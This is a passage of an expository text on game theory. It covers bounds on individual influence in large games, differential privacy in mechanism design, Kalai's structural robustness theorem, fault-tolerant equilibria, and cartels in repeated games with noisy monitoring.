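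A related calculation limits the number of influential players. Becker (2012), in *A note on the number of α-pivotal players*, derives such limits by splitting the outcome's variance into parts, an argument that Mailath and Postlewaite had already used in an appendix in 1990. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. With fair coins, player i's input accounts for v_i²/4 of it, and since the inputs are independent, these parts cannot add up to more than the whole:

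v_1² + … + v_n² ≤ 1.

Fewer than 1/α² players can have influence above α. For example, fewer than a hundred people can have more than 10% influence on a decision, whether in a village or a country of a hundred million.

These results allow for a dictator, whose influence of 1 uses up the entire sum of squares and leaves everyone else with zero, so average influence is 1/n. According to *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018), total influence is 1 under a dictator and of order √n under majority rule, the highest for any voting rule. With 10,001 voters, majority rule produces a total of about 80. If a country left a decision to a committee of 63 people who vote by majority, each member would have about 10% influence regardless of the country's population. A committee of 63 is close to the largest group in which everyone can have that much influence.

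### Why noise and independence matter

Suppose a petition succeeds only if all n people sign it. If everybody is certain to sign, each person can make it fail by refusing, so everyone has influence 1, however large n is. Now suppose each signature gets lost in the post with probability 1%, independently of the others. One person's signature then matters only if all the others arrive, which has probability 0.99^(n−1). This probability is 91% with ten people, 37% with a hundred and 0.004% with a thousand.

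The general bound depends on the amount of noise. Gradwohl and colleagues call a player pivotal if, with probability above p, her input moves the expected outcome by more than α. For an outcome between 0 and 1, their theorem implies that fewer than 2/(pα²) players can be pivotal, so the bound allows more pivotal players when influential inputs are rarer. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) study repeated play with the same kind of individual noise in *Repeated Games with Many Players*.

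The inputs must also be pairwise independent, which means that knowing one player's input gives no information about any other single player's. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that their bound needs no stronger form of independence. If all voters copy the same newspaper, each vote predicts the result perfectly, and the formula gives every voter an influence of 1. The formula then measures how well one vote predicts the others, since no single voter could change the result by voting differently.

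The largest influence any one voter has also has a lower bound. Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that if n voters flip independent fair coins and both results are about equally likely, some voter decides the result with probability of at least order log(n)/n. Gradwohl and colleagues construct an example in which this lower bound disappears when the votes are only pairwise independent.

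A small influence can still be worth using. If a decision is worth $1 million to someone, a 0.8% influence on it is worth $8,000 to her. The bounds limit what a person can gain only if her stake does not grow as fast as her influence shrinks.

### The cost of having no influence

Having little influence removes a person's incentive to lie in a market for bread, but it also removes her incentive to pay in a vote on a bridge that everyone can use. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky illustrate their theorem with people who each compare the cost of contributing to a public good with their influence on whether it is provided. Someone asked to give $1 towards a project worth $50 to her will do so only if her gift raises the project's chance of going ahead by at least two percentage points. The bound on pivotal players therefore limits the number of contributors, however large the town is.

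Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, when each person alone knows how much she would gain or lose from a yes. If these gains and losses are independent across people, then under very mild conditions the probability of an efficient yes decision goes to zero as the group grows, however the scheme is designed. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient.

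Suppose a town can build a bridge for $12 per resident. Each resident values the bridge at either $30 or $10, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The average value is $20, so a large town should almost certainly build. But no resident can be made to pay more than the bridge is worth to her, and the payments must cover the cost on average.

Let q be the probability that the town builds the bridge. Let v be the average influence, which is how much a resident raises that probability by reporting $30 instead of $10. A resident who reports $10 will pay at most $10 times the probability of getting the bridge. The town can charge her more for reporting $30, but at most $30 times v more, or she would report $10 and keep the difference. Averaged over both kinds of resident, expected payments come to at most 10q + 10v per head, while the expected cost is 12q. Covering the cost therefore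 requires

q ≤ 5v.

Each resident's value is set by a fair coin flip, so v is at most what it would be under majority rule. Whatever scheme the town uses, the probability that it builds the bridge is at most 40% with 101 residents, 4% with 10,001 and 0.4% with a million.

The town can avoid this result by dropping one of the assumptions behind it. It could tax everyone $12 and build the bridge, which would leave the residents who value it at $10 slightly worse off. Or it could put up a gate and charge $25 to cross. About half the residents would pay, raising about $12.50 per resident. A resident must now pay to cross, so it no longer matters that she has almost no influence on whether the bridge is built. But the gate keeps out the other half, although letting them cross would cost nothing.

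### Privacy as a limit on influence

The limits derived from coin flips hold only when participants don't know what the others will do. A voter who learns that the others are tied can decide the result in an electorate of any size. A designer can remove this power by adding randomness to the mechanism itself.

Differential privacy is a precise way to do so. Computer scientists devised it to protect people whose data enter a computation, by ensuring that the result reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for any two reports t and t′ that one participant could make, any reports by the others, and any set O of outcomes,

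Pr[M(t, others) is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′, others) is in O].

Here ε measures privacy, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.01, one participant's report can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 1% of its value.

Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar observed in 2007 that such a mechanism is also approximately truthful, as Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, recount. Suppose a participant's utility from each outcome lies between 0 and 1, and she expects U if she is honest. A lie multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most e^ε, so it gives her at most e^ε·U. Her gain is therefore at most

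(e^ε − 1)·U ≤ e^ε − 1,

which is about 0.01 when ε = 0.01. This holds even if she knows everyone else's report, and for any number of participants.

For example, an election official could count the yes votes among 10,001 ballots and add a random number from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. If the random number is typically around 100 votes, the result is differentially private with ε = 0.01. A voter who knows that the others are tied can then change the probability of a yes by only about 0.5 percentage points. However, the noise sometimes makes the result wrong. It reverses the result 30% of the time if the yes side has 50 votes more than half, but only 0.3% of the time if it has 500 more than half. A given amount of noise matters less in a larger electorate.

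Noise also affects the finances of a public project. In *Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise*, Pourbabaee and Echenique (2023) study decisions such as whether a town should build a bridge, when the mechanism randomly flips people's reports so that anyone can claim noise changed her report. They examine the designer's trade-off among making efficient decisions, raising revenue, and matching the decisions that would be made without noise.

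Privacy removes most of the effect any one report has on the outcome, so participants have little to gain from either lying or being honest. Someone with a slight reason to lie, such as a dislike of revealing her income, may therefore do so. Kearns and colleagues mention two remedies from other work. One combines the private mechanism with another that explicitly punishes lies, and the other adds payments to a particular private mechanism to make honesty exactly optimal.

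### Groups of colluders

A joint change of reports by k participants is equivalent to k individual changes made in sequence. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(kε), and a member of the group gains at most e^(kε) − 1. For large groups this bound exceeds 1, the most anyone could gain. Honesty also gives at least e^(−kε) times the utility from lying, which yields a tighter bound of 1 − e^(−kε) on the gain.

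| Colluders (k), with ε = 0.01 | e^(kε) − 1 | 1 − e^(−kε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 147 | 0.993 |

The guarantee gives almost no protection against groups much larger than 1/ε. One person with a hundred false accounts counts as a hundred colluders.

A small group can have a large influence even when the other voters are unpredictable. In an election with 10,001 voters, if a hundred people agree to vote the same way and the other voters flip fair coins, the hundred decide the result about 68% of the time, although they make up only 1% of the electorate. Gradwohl and colleagues prove a weaker limit for groups. They show that if a certain number of players are set aside, no small group among the rest is pivotal. That number does not depend on the total number of players, but it grows in proportion to the size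 of the groups considered.

### Coordinating a large game

A mediator who tells people what to do can give them influence they don't have in the game itself. Kearns and colleagues describe n people who each choose between the beach and the mountains. Everyone likes company. If a fraction p of the others go to the beach, a beach lover gets 10p there and 5(1 − p) in the mountains, while a mountain lover gets 5p at the beach and 10(1 − p) in the mountains. One person's choice barely affects anyone else's payoff, and in some equilibria everyone goes to the same place.

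Now suppose a mediator collects people's types and follows a perverse rule that sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half are beach lovers and to the mountains otherwise. With 501 mountain lovers and 500 beach lovers, everybody goes to the beach and a mountain lover gets 5. If one mountain lover refuses to take part, exactly half of the remaining reports come from beach lovers, so the mediator sends everyone to the mountains. She goes there too and gets 10, and her gain would be the same with a million people.

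Kearns and colleagues design a mediator whose advice to others barely depends on any one person's report. The advice is meant to produce a correlated equilibrium, which is a random plan of action for all players such that nobody can gain by departing from her own part once she learns it. The mediator satisfies joint differential privacy, which applies the inequality from ordinary differential privacy only to the advice that everyone else receives. Applying it to a person's own advice as well would be too strict, since good advice to a beach lover has to reflect that she loves the beach.

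Suppose the plan is an approximate correlated equilibrium, meaning that a player who takes part can gain at most α by ignoring her advice. Staying out changes the others' advice so little that she gains at most about ε more. Taking part and following the advice is therefore approximately optimal, since any other choice gains her at most ε + α, plus a small allowance δ for rare failures of privacy.

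The mediator computes the plan by simulating players who repeatedly adjust their behaviour with a "no-regret" algorithm. The algorithm ensures that, over many rounds, each player could have gained little by systematically replacing some of her actions with others. When this holds for every player, their average play is an approximate correlated equilibrium. The mediator adds noise to the payoffs from which the simulated players learn, which masks the influence of any one player's type on the others. The noise does limited damage to the result because the algorithms tolerate noisy payoffs.

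Adding noise improves privacy (lowers ε) but makes the advice worse (raises α). If one player can change another's payoff by at most 1/n, α is of order 1/(ε√n), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions. The sum ε + α is smallest when ε is of order n^(−1/4). The possible gain then shrinks at the same rate, so making it ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many players.

This mediator cannot force players to take part or follow its advice, but it must verify the types of those who take part so that they cannot lie about them. The method also requires one player's effect on another's payoff to fall faster than 1/√n. A follow-up, *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015), reports that all large games in which each player has little effect on others have approximate equilibria where changing one player's payoffs hardly alters the joint behaviour of the rest.

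### Learners trained with privacy

The same reasoning applies to real learners that adjust their behaviour in response to the people or programs they deal with. Suppose a manipulator acts against her immediate interest for a while to teach them habits that will benefit her later. If their training is ε-differentially private with respect to everything she does, her actions change the probability of any later behaviour by a factor of at most e^ε. With later payoffs between 0 and 1, her actions can therefore raise her expected later payoff by at most e^ε − 1, and her net gain is that increase minus the payoff she gave up while teaching them.

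The guarantee must cover a participant's whole history, because small effects accumulate over many interactions. If each of a thousand interactions is private with ε = 0.001, adding the values of ε gives a total of 1, which allows a gain of up to 0.63. A composition theorem that Kearns and colleagues use lowers the total to about 0.17, and the possible gain to less than 0.2, if one accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

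The privacy guarantee must also cover the learners jointly if the manipulator cares about what they do as a group. A thousand learners that are each private with ε = 0.01 may together be private only with ε = 10, which is practically no protection. If her payoff is an average over separate dealings with each learner, the individual guarantees still limit her gain to about 1%. But if she profits when more than half of them adopt some convention, she might gain far more by slightly influencing each of them.

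Privacy does not limit how much a participant can gain by responding to the learners' existing behaviour. If they overpay for bread, she can profit by selling it to them. Similarly, a bidder in a pay-as-bid auction can gain by bidding below her value without influencing anyone. Learners that hardly react to any one participant also cannot punish her for cheating them.

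## Kalai's theorem on the robustness of large games

A mediator can limit each participant's influence by adding noise. Ehud Kalai proved that many large games don't need a mediator, because the players' own unpredictability has a similar effect. His theorem also doesn't assume, as most of the results so far do, that everybody acts at the same time. In practice, some people buy before others, voters read polls and bidders hear rumours. Such details can destroy an equilibrium in a small game, but under Kalai's conditions they hardly matter in a large one.

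### The computer-choice game

In Kalai's main example, each of n players chooses one of two computers, I or M. Each player is equally likely to prefer I or M, whatever the others prefer, and knows only her own taste. She earns 0.1 if she chooses her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of the other players who choose the same computer.

If everyone chooses at once, there is an equilibrium in which all players choose their favourites. Each expects half of the others to match her whichever computer she takes, so the 0.1 decides the matter. (There are two other simple equilibria, in which everybody chooses I or everybody chooses M.)

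Suppose a player can change her mind after seeing the others' choices. If a share p of them chose her favourite, she earns 0.1 + 0.9p by sticking with it and 0.9(1 − p) by switching. She regrets her choice only if p is below 4/9, or 44.4%.

| Number of other players | Chance that a given player regrets her choice | Chance that at least one player does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
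| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

With 10 others, somebody almost always has regrets, because the smaller camp has at most five members and each has at most four of the ten others on her side. With 1,000 others, a split as uneven as four to six is very rare.

Choosing in turn has a similar effect. With two players whose tastes differ, the second earns 0.9 by copying the first and 0.1 by taking her favourite. In a larger group, a player who expects everyone after her to choose their favourites should give up hers only if the rival computer leads by more than a ninth of the number of other players. A lead of one is enough in a group of fewer than ten, but with 1,000 others the lead must be at least 112.

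### Conditions and conclusion

The theorem covers families of games of all sizes that meet four conditions. All the games draw their types and actions from the same finite lists. Players' types are statistically independent. Payoffs are semi-anonymous, which means that a player's payoff depends on the other players only through the share of them with each combination of type and action. The payoff functions, which take values between 0 and 1, are uniformly equicontinuous. This means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that changing the shares by less than δ changes nobody's payoff by more than ε, and the same δ works for every player in every game of the family.

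Kalai proves that for any ε above zero there are constants a and b, with b below 1, such that the following holds for every equilibrium of every n-player game in the family. Whatever alterations one makes to the rules, within certain limits, there is a probability of at least

1 − a·bⁿ

that play never reaches a point where some player could gain more than ε by changing her plan from there on. The chance of a serious temptation thus falls exponentially with the number of players. Kalai published the final version of the theorem in 2004.

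Players can have different payoff functions and different probabilities of being each type, as long as everyone knows these probabilities. Kalai calls this knowledge a strong assumption because it allows players to predict the shares correctly before the game begins.

### What may change

Players may move in any order, including one that depends on earlier moves. They may learn some or all of what others have done, talk to one another, revise their choices repeatedly or commit in advance. Kalai's *Partially-Specified Large Games* (2005) extends the theorem to altered games with additional players, one of whom might set the rules. He named this property structural robustness.

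The theorem covers only alterations that meet three conditions. Players' types must have the same probabilities as in the original game. Each player must still be able to secure any action she originally had, whatever the others do. Her payoff must depend on everyone's types and final actions exactly as before. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule that bans computer M or an outsider who pays people to choose I.

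Kalai (2006), in *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, imagines people playing the computer-choice game on a website, where they can click on their choice at any time before the end of the week. An analyst would not know who chooses first, who can see whose choice, or whether people can change their minds. If the game is large, the analyst can treat it as if everyone chose at once, and the equilibria found this way will remain equilibria regardless of these details.

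The altered game may also have new equilibria, which can be much better for the players. Suppose players can delegate their choice to an outsider who wants everyone to have the same computer and picks the one most delegators prefer. If everybody delegates, they earn about 0.95 each on average, compared with 0.55 when they all choose their favourites. But choosing favourites remains an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone has nobody to coordinate with. Kalai suggests that this helps explain why societies find it so hard to replace inefficient keyboard layouts and systems of measurement.

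Kalai also applies the theorem to a market in which each trader owns an apple or a banana and decides whether to keep it or trade it for the other fruit. The numbers of apples and bananas offered determine the price. In a small market, traders who see the final price may wish they had chosen differently. In a large market the price is predictable, so traders rarely have much reason to trade again. They choose almost as price takers would, although the model does not assume that anyone ignores her effect on the price.

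### Why hindsight changes little

The proof begins with the case where all players act simultaneously and then see everyone's types and actions. Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, shows that equilibria of large games are hindsight stable, meaning that with high probability no player could gain more than ε by revising her action afterward.

Take any combination of type and action, such as preferring I and choosing I. Because players are independent, the share of them with this combination is probably close to its expected value. A standard inequality puts the chance that it misses by more than δ at no more than 2e^(−2δ²n). With C possible combinations, the chance that any of the shares misses by more than δ is at most

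2C·e^(−2δ²n).

Call an outcome typical if all the shares are within δ of their expected values. Continuity ensures that payoffs vary little between typical outcomes, so a player's gain from switching between two actions varies little too, say by at most s. Now suppose that at some typical outcome she could gain r by switching. She would then gain at least r − s at every other typical outcome, and lose at most 1 at the rest. If q is the probability of an atypical outcome, given her own type and action, a decision to switch in advance would have gained her on average at least

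(r − s)(1 − q) − q.

This cannot be positive, because her original action was optimal in equilibrium. Therefore

r ≤ s + q/(1 − q).

A small δ makes s small, and a large n then makes q small, so no typical outcome leaves her with much to regret.

An exponential rate does not guarantee a useful bound for a moderate number of players. Suppose there are two types and two actions, and the shares have to stay within half a percentage point of their expected values. The bound is then 8e^(−n/20,000), which is above 1, and therefore useless, until there are about 42,000 players. It falls to 0.0004 at 200,000. The true probabilities can be small with far fewer players, as the computer-choice game shows.

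The allowance of ε is necessary even in very large games. Suppose the colour game has a thousand players in Ann's role, who want to match the other group, and a thousand in Bob's, who want to differ from it. In one equilibrium, everybody flips a coin. The groups rarely split exactly in half, so afterwards some players could nearly always do slightly better by switching colour. But a player in Ann's role could gain more than 0.1 only if the other group's split is more uneven than 55 to 45, which has a probability of about 0.0014.

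Kalai's theorem goes further than Schmeidler's existence result for a continuum of players. It implies that when players randomise, the actions they end up playing will themselves almost certainly form an approximate equilibrium.

### From hindsight to any order of play

Hindsight stability applies to a player who learns everything, but partial information can cause more regret than full information. Kalai's example is a parent who does not insure a child's car. In hindsight, the parent will probably be glad to have saved the money, because accidents are rare. But the parent may regret the decision on a night when the child is late home, which happens more often than an accident.

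To limit how often this happens, Kalai fixes a player and considers the set W of outcomes at which she could gain more than ε with full hindsight. Let ρ be an upper bound on its probability. Now suppose that at some point in an altered game, given what she knows so far, she could gain more than ε + ζ on average by changing her plan. She would gain at most 1 if the outcome is in W and at most ε otherwise, so the probability of W at that point must be greater than ζ. If such moments occur with probability v, W has an overall probability of at least ζv. Since this cannot exceed ρ,

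v ≤ ρ/ζ.

The chance that any of the n players ever faces such a temptation is therefore at most nρ/ζ. For example, if ρ is one in a billion, ζ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 players, this chance is at most one in 10,000. The bound still goes to zero as n grows, because ρ falls exponentially.

The computer-choice game illustrates this. A player who watches 1,000 others choose their favourites in turn is tempted to switch only if the rival computer takes a lead of at least 112. The chance that this ever happens is less than twice the chance that the rival has such a lead at the end, so it is still below 0.0005.

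This argument assumes that a player cannot change what the others do by changing her own plan. The equilibrium strategies in Kalai's altered games satisfy this assumption by definition. Players who have already moved do not revise their choices, and those still to move choose with the same probabilities as in the original game, whatever they have seen.

### Experts and shared information

A game in which all players but one, an expert, want to match the expert's choice of computer shows why payoffs must be continuous. If all players choose at once, there is an equilibrium in which the expert chooses the computer he prefers and the others flip coins. Once they see his choice, about half of them would each gain 1 by switching. If the expert moves first, this is no longer an equilibrium, because the others can copy him. With a million players, his preference changes the distribution of types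 by only one part in a million, yet the others' payoffs still jump.

Kalai also describes an expert who has no special role in the payoffs but is the only player who knows which computer is better. This expert has influence for the same reason as a trader who alone knows that the harvest has failed.

Kalai shows that it is enough for payoffs to be continuous near the expected shares, so the result still holds if there are sudden jumps far from them. In the pandemic game, for instance, when about half of people are likely to go out, it would not matter if the payoff from going out collapsed once 90% were out.

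Independence matters because the shares must be predictable. Gradwohl and Kalai illustrate this with a variant of the pandemic game, set on an evening when a television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. On average, two thirds of the players know which it is, and they go out only if it is bad. The rest do not know or care whether it is good. They earn 0.5 if they stay home and, if they go out, 1 minus the share of other players who are out.

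In one equilibrium, the uninformed players decide by flipping coins. If the programme is good, about one sixth of the population goes out, and going out is worth 5/6. If it is bad, about five sixths go out, and going out is worth only 1/6. Either way, half of the uninformed players could have gained 1/3 by choosing differently. Adding players does not change this, because the share who go out still settles near one of two values, and the uninformed players cannot tell which.

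Robustness can hold even with some dependence between types. Gradwohl and Kalai report that pairwise independence is enough. In *t-Wise Independence with Local Dependencies* (2007), Gradwohl and Yehudayoff explain that Kalai needed full independence because his proof repeatedly uses a Chernoff bound, an inequality like the one given above for shares. They derive a similar inequality for limited correlation, which Gradwohl and Omer Reingold used to generalise the theorem. These results cover cases where players' types depend on those of a few neighbours, but not a broadcast that reaches two thirds of the population.

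### Without anonymity or continuity

Kalai's theorem does not cover the social-network game because that game is not semi-anonymous, even when every player has many neighbours and strategic sensitivity is low. Deb and Kalai (2015), in *Stability in large Bayesian games with heterogeneous players*, prove hindsight stability for such games without assuming anonymity, and allow infinitely many types and actions. The proof that hindsight stability leads to structural robustness does not use anonymity either, so the equilibria of these games also survive changes in the order of play.

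Gradwohl and Reingold, in *Partial exposure in large games*, drop the restriction on how much one player can affect another, but let players see the types and actions of only a random sample of the others. If this sample is not too large, a player probably has little to gain by revising her action, whatever the payoff functions are. In a game with an expert and a thousand other players, for example, someone who sees ten people at random has only a 1% chance of seeing the expert. Gradwohl and Reingold also show that players would decline to look at such a sample if it cost them even a small amount.

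### Players who deviate arbitrarily

The analysis so far assumes that everyone except the potential manipulator follows the equilibrium. In *Fault tolerance in large games*, Gradwohl and Reingold (2014) study what happens if some players behave irrationally or collude. They call an equilibrium fault tolerant if, whatever a certain number of players do, the others still have almost no reason to change their actions.

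When each player has little effect on others, fault tolerance follows from a short calculation. Suppose one player can change another's payoff by at most 1/n. If t players deviate, they lower the payoff from someone's equilibrium action by at most t/n, and raise the payoff from any alternative by at most t/n. The alternative was no better to begin with, so she can now gain at most

2t/n

by switching. If 5% of the players behave arbitrarily, the others can gain at most 0.1 each by responding, however large the game is.

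Gradwohl and Reingold prove that in games with low strategic sensitivity, every equilibrium tolerates a constant share of deviators. For anonymous games whose payoffs may jump, they prove only that at least one equilibrium tolerates a number of deviators of order √n, which is a shrinking share of the players as the game grows. A limit of exactly √n, for example, would be 1% of 10,000 players but only 0.1% of a million.

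*Viable Nash Equilibria* (Kalai, 2020) uses the same idea to measure how fragile an equilibrium is. The defection index of an equilibrium is the smallest number of deviators who can make some other player's equilibrium action no longer her best. In Kalai's example, three Democrats and five Republicans each choose E or F, and each player earns one point for every member of the other party who chooses differently. In one equilibrium, all the Democrats choose F and all the Republicans choose E. One deviator gives nobody else a reason to switch. But if two Democrats move to E, a Republican earns 1 by staying with E and 2 by choosing F, so the index is 2.

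The formation index is the number of committed players needed to bring about an equilibrium, and it equals the number of players minus the defection index. Here the formation index is 6. If any six players commit to their party's choice, the other two can do no better than follow, whatever each expects the other to do.

An exact index can make a stable equilibrium look fragile. In the pandemic game's symmetric equilibrium, everyone is indifferent between going out and staying at home, so a single person who unexpectedly goes out makes staying at home strictly better for everyone else. The index is therefore 1, even though with a million players each of them would gain less than a millionth by responding. If we ignore gains below 0.05, at least 5% of the population must deviate to upset the equilibrium. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) instead looks for equilibria with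 a required level of tolerance.

An equilibrium can be fragile even by the approximate measure when the population is large. *Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2023) gives an example in which 100,000 citizens each decide whether to rebel. The government jails one rebel at random. A rebel earns 2 if she stays free and −1 if she goes to jail, while anyone who obeys earns 0. Universal obedience is an equilibrium, because a lone rebel is certain to go to jail. But once one citizen rebels, each of the other 99,999 expects to earn 0.5 by becoming the second rebel, and so has a reason to deviate. The game is anonymous, but Kalai's theorem does not apply because the payoff from rebelling jumps when the number of other rebels goes from zero to one.

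A harsher government could jail up to 100 rebels, lowering the payoff of each by 365. Rebelling would then be worthwhile only if at least 18,350 people took part.

Some evidence suggests that such thresholds affect behaviour. Kalai and Kalai cite an experiment with stag-hunt games, in which joining a hunt is worthwhile only if enough others join. Participation fell as the required number rose.

### Players who respond

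Structural robustness concerns Nash equilibrium, which, unlike the stricter standard of subgame perfection, does not require players to respond sensibly to moves that the equilibrium rules out. Kalai shows the difference with a game in which n women and then n men choose computer I or M, one after another, after seeing all earlier choices. A man's payoff is the share of the population that he matches, multiplied by 0.9 if he chooses M. For women, the 0.9 applies to I instead.

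Everybody choosing I is a Nash equilibrium in either order of play. With one woman and one man, however, this equilibrium requires the man to choose I even if the woman has chosen M, although he would do better to match her. If she expects him to respond rationally, she chooses M and earns 1 instead of 0.9. The same reasoning, applied backwards from the last man, shows that everybody choosing M is the only subgame-perfect outcome for any number of players.

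Kalai argues that this matters less in a large game. With a million women and a million men, the first woman to choose M earns more than 0.9 only if over 90% of the population ends up with M. If everyone after her still chose I, a woman would gain by choosing M only once about 947,000 women had already done so. The first woman therefore has to rely on a very long chain of people who each expect those after them to follow, not just on the next player being rational.

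If players expect one another to copy the first mover, she can have as much influence in a large game as in a small one. Suppose a million people in the computer-choice game all copy whoever chooses first. Copying is optimal for each of them, because anyone who chose the other computer would match nobody and earn at most 0.1. The first mover therefore decides what everyone buys, and she can earn 1 by picking her favourite.

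This does not contradict Kalai's theorem, because copying is one of the new equilibria that arise when players move in turn. The theorem covers equilibria of the simultaneous game, in which strategies do not depend on earlier moves. If the others choose their favourites regardless of what she does, she gains nothing by moving first. The theorem does show that a follower gains little by responding to the first mover when the other followers do not. But it does not limit what a first mover can gain against players who adapt to her, whether because they expect others to adapt or because of how they learn.

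The theorem also requires that the final actions determine everyone's payoffs. Gradwohl and Kalai point out that even playing the same game twice and adding up the payoffs violates this requirement, since a player's action in the first round can affect her payoff in the second.

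## Repeated play and influence over later behaviour

Kalai's theorem does not cover repeated games, in which a player's action can benefit her later by changing what others do. A seller may keep to a cartel's quota because she fears the others will retaliate if she breaks it, or a player may cooperate today in the hope that others will cooperate tomorrow. Whether one participant can influence others in this way in a large population depends mostly on how well the others can see what she does.

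### A cartel of any size

In the n-seller market, each seller would earn 1/6 if they all sold 1/3, but only about 1/8 if they competed. If the market opens only once, a cartel with this quota fails because each seller gains by exceeding it. Now suppose the market opens every day forever, and every seller sees what the others sold. The sellers agree to sell 1/3 each until someone cheats, and then to sell the one-day equilibrium output, n/(2n + 1), every day after that.

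A seller who cheats gains on the first day and loses on every later one. The most she can gain is

(n − 1)²/(18n(n + 2)),

and each later day costs her

(n − 1)²/(6(2n + 1)²).

Economists describe patience by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is what a dollar tomorrow is worth as a share of a dollar today. All her later losses together are then worth δ/(1 − δ) times one day's loss. Cheating does not pay if this total is at least as large as her gain, which means that

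δ ≥ (2n + 1)²/((2n + 1)² + 3n(n + 2)).

The threshold is 0.51 for two sellers and 0.57 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 4/7, so a million sellers need only slightly more patience than two. The threat is credible because once the others have switched to the one-day equilibrium, no seller gains by producing anything else.

This is an instance of the folk theorem. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, state informally that if players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any payoffs that give each player more than her minmax value. That value is the most she can secure when all the others act to minimise her payoff. The theorem covers both cooperation that benefits everyone and arrangements in which one favoured seller produces as much as she likes while the others keep to their quotas.

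The required patience can still depend on n through the payoffs. *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) examines repeated Cournot markets as the number of firms grows. The folk theorem holds in the limit only if both demand grows at the same rate as the number of firms and the Cournot price stays below the highest possible marginal cost. The n-seller market meets both conditions. Osborne's market with a constant unit cost of 30 fails the second, even if demand grows with the number of firms. If a hundred such firms share the monopoly profit equally, a firm that cheats can expand without raising its unit cost and earn about 25 times its share in a single day.

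### The paradox of the continuum

In the continuum version of the n-seller market, a seller who cheats on the cartel sells 2/3 and earns 2/9 instead of 1/6. Her extra output changes neither the price nor the distribution of outputs, so the others cannot react to it if they see only these. Every seller therefore maximises her profit that day, and the cartel collapses however patient the sellers are. Faingold and Sannikov use the same reasoning for a continuum of small players who face one large player. When only the distribution of the small players' actions is public, each small player maximises her current payoff in every equilibrium.

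So if δ is 0.6, the cartel is stable at every finite n and impossible in the continuum. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, show that this kind of jump is general in a simple strategic setting, and mention corporate takeovers as an example. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 now and would be worth $20 under a new owner, who offers $12 a share and needs to buy half of them. In a continuum, nobody sells, because a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed would rather keep a $20 share. With a thousand shareholders with one share each, there is an equilibrium in which exactly 500 sell. If any of them refused, the bid would fail and her share would be worth $10.

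A little noise makes both the takeover and the cartel much harder, because the takeover depends on everyone knowing exactly how many will sell, and the cartel on everyone noticing a single cheat among a million sellers.

### One defector in a noisy total

Suppose n players decide in every round whether to contribute to a common project. A recorder misreads each player's action with probability 0.1, independently, and everyone sees only the total number of recorded contributions. A player who contributes adds 0.9 to the expected total, and one who defects adds 0.1, so one defection lowers the expected total by 0.8. Each record has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the total has a standard deviation of 0.3√n.

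A defection moves the expected total by 0.27 standard deviations with 100 players, but by only 0.027 with 10,000. The others cannot tell such a small shift from chance. The defection changes the probability of retaliation by at most about 1.06/√n, whatever rule they use to decide when to retaliate.

Pai and colleagues derive a limit on incentives from this kind of calculation. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 in each round, and one player's action changes the probability of any signal, or set of signals, by at most γ. If she deviates once, her average later payoff can then fall by at most γ. Payoffs in the current round have a weight of 1 − δ and later ones a weight of δ, so the fear of retaliation can outweigh a current gain g only if

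(1 − δ)g ≤ δγ.

Therefore, in equilibrium, no player can gain more than δγ/(1 − δ) in the current round by switching to another action. The general theorem covers signals that are (ε, γ)-differentially private, and its bound has ε + γ in place of γ.

| Players (n) | Effect of one defection, in standard deviations | Largest change in any probability (γ) | Limit on current gain, δ = 0.9 | Limit on current gain, δ = 0.99 |
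|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.96 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.096 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 0.0096 | 0.11 |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 1, the most anyone could gain. When the limit is small, each round's play must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and repetition adds little. Pai and colleagues show that if players receive private signals instead of a public one, each round's play is close to a correlated equilibrium. This result requires the privacy condition to hold for all players' signals taken together.

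A player might give up some payoff in one round to influence others who see only the signals. As with learners trained with privacy, doing so can raise her average later payoff by at most γ, but her influence can accumulate if she keeps trying.

### Earlier theorems on noisy observation

Economists proved limit theorems of this kind well before Pai and colleagues calculated rates. George Stigler had described cartels whose members watch for signs of cheating. Green (1982), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, shows that firms in a large market are not visible enough to sustain such a cartel unless extraordinarily precise information is available. He proves this for markets that grow by replication and for a more general model of markets with many agents. According to Pai and colleagues, Green considers only trigger strategies, under which firms keep to an agreement until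 the public signal suggests cheating and then punish.

Sabourian's *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes* (1990) removes that restriction. The players see a random outcome whose probabilities depend only on the share of players who take each action. Under further assumptions, in any equilibrium whose threats the players would carry out, they play an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the one-round game in each round.

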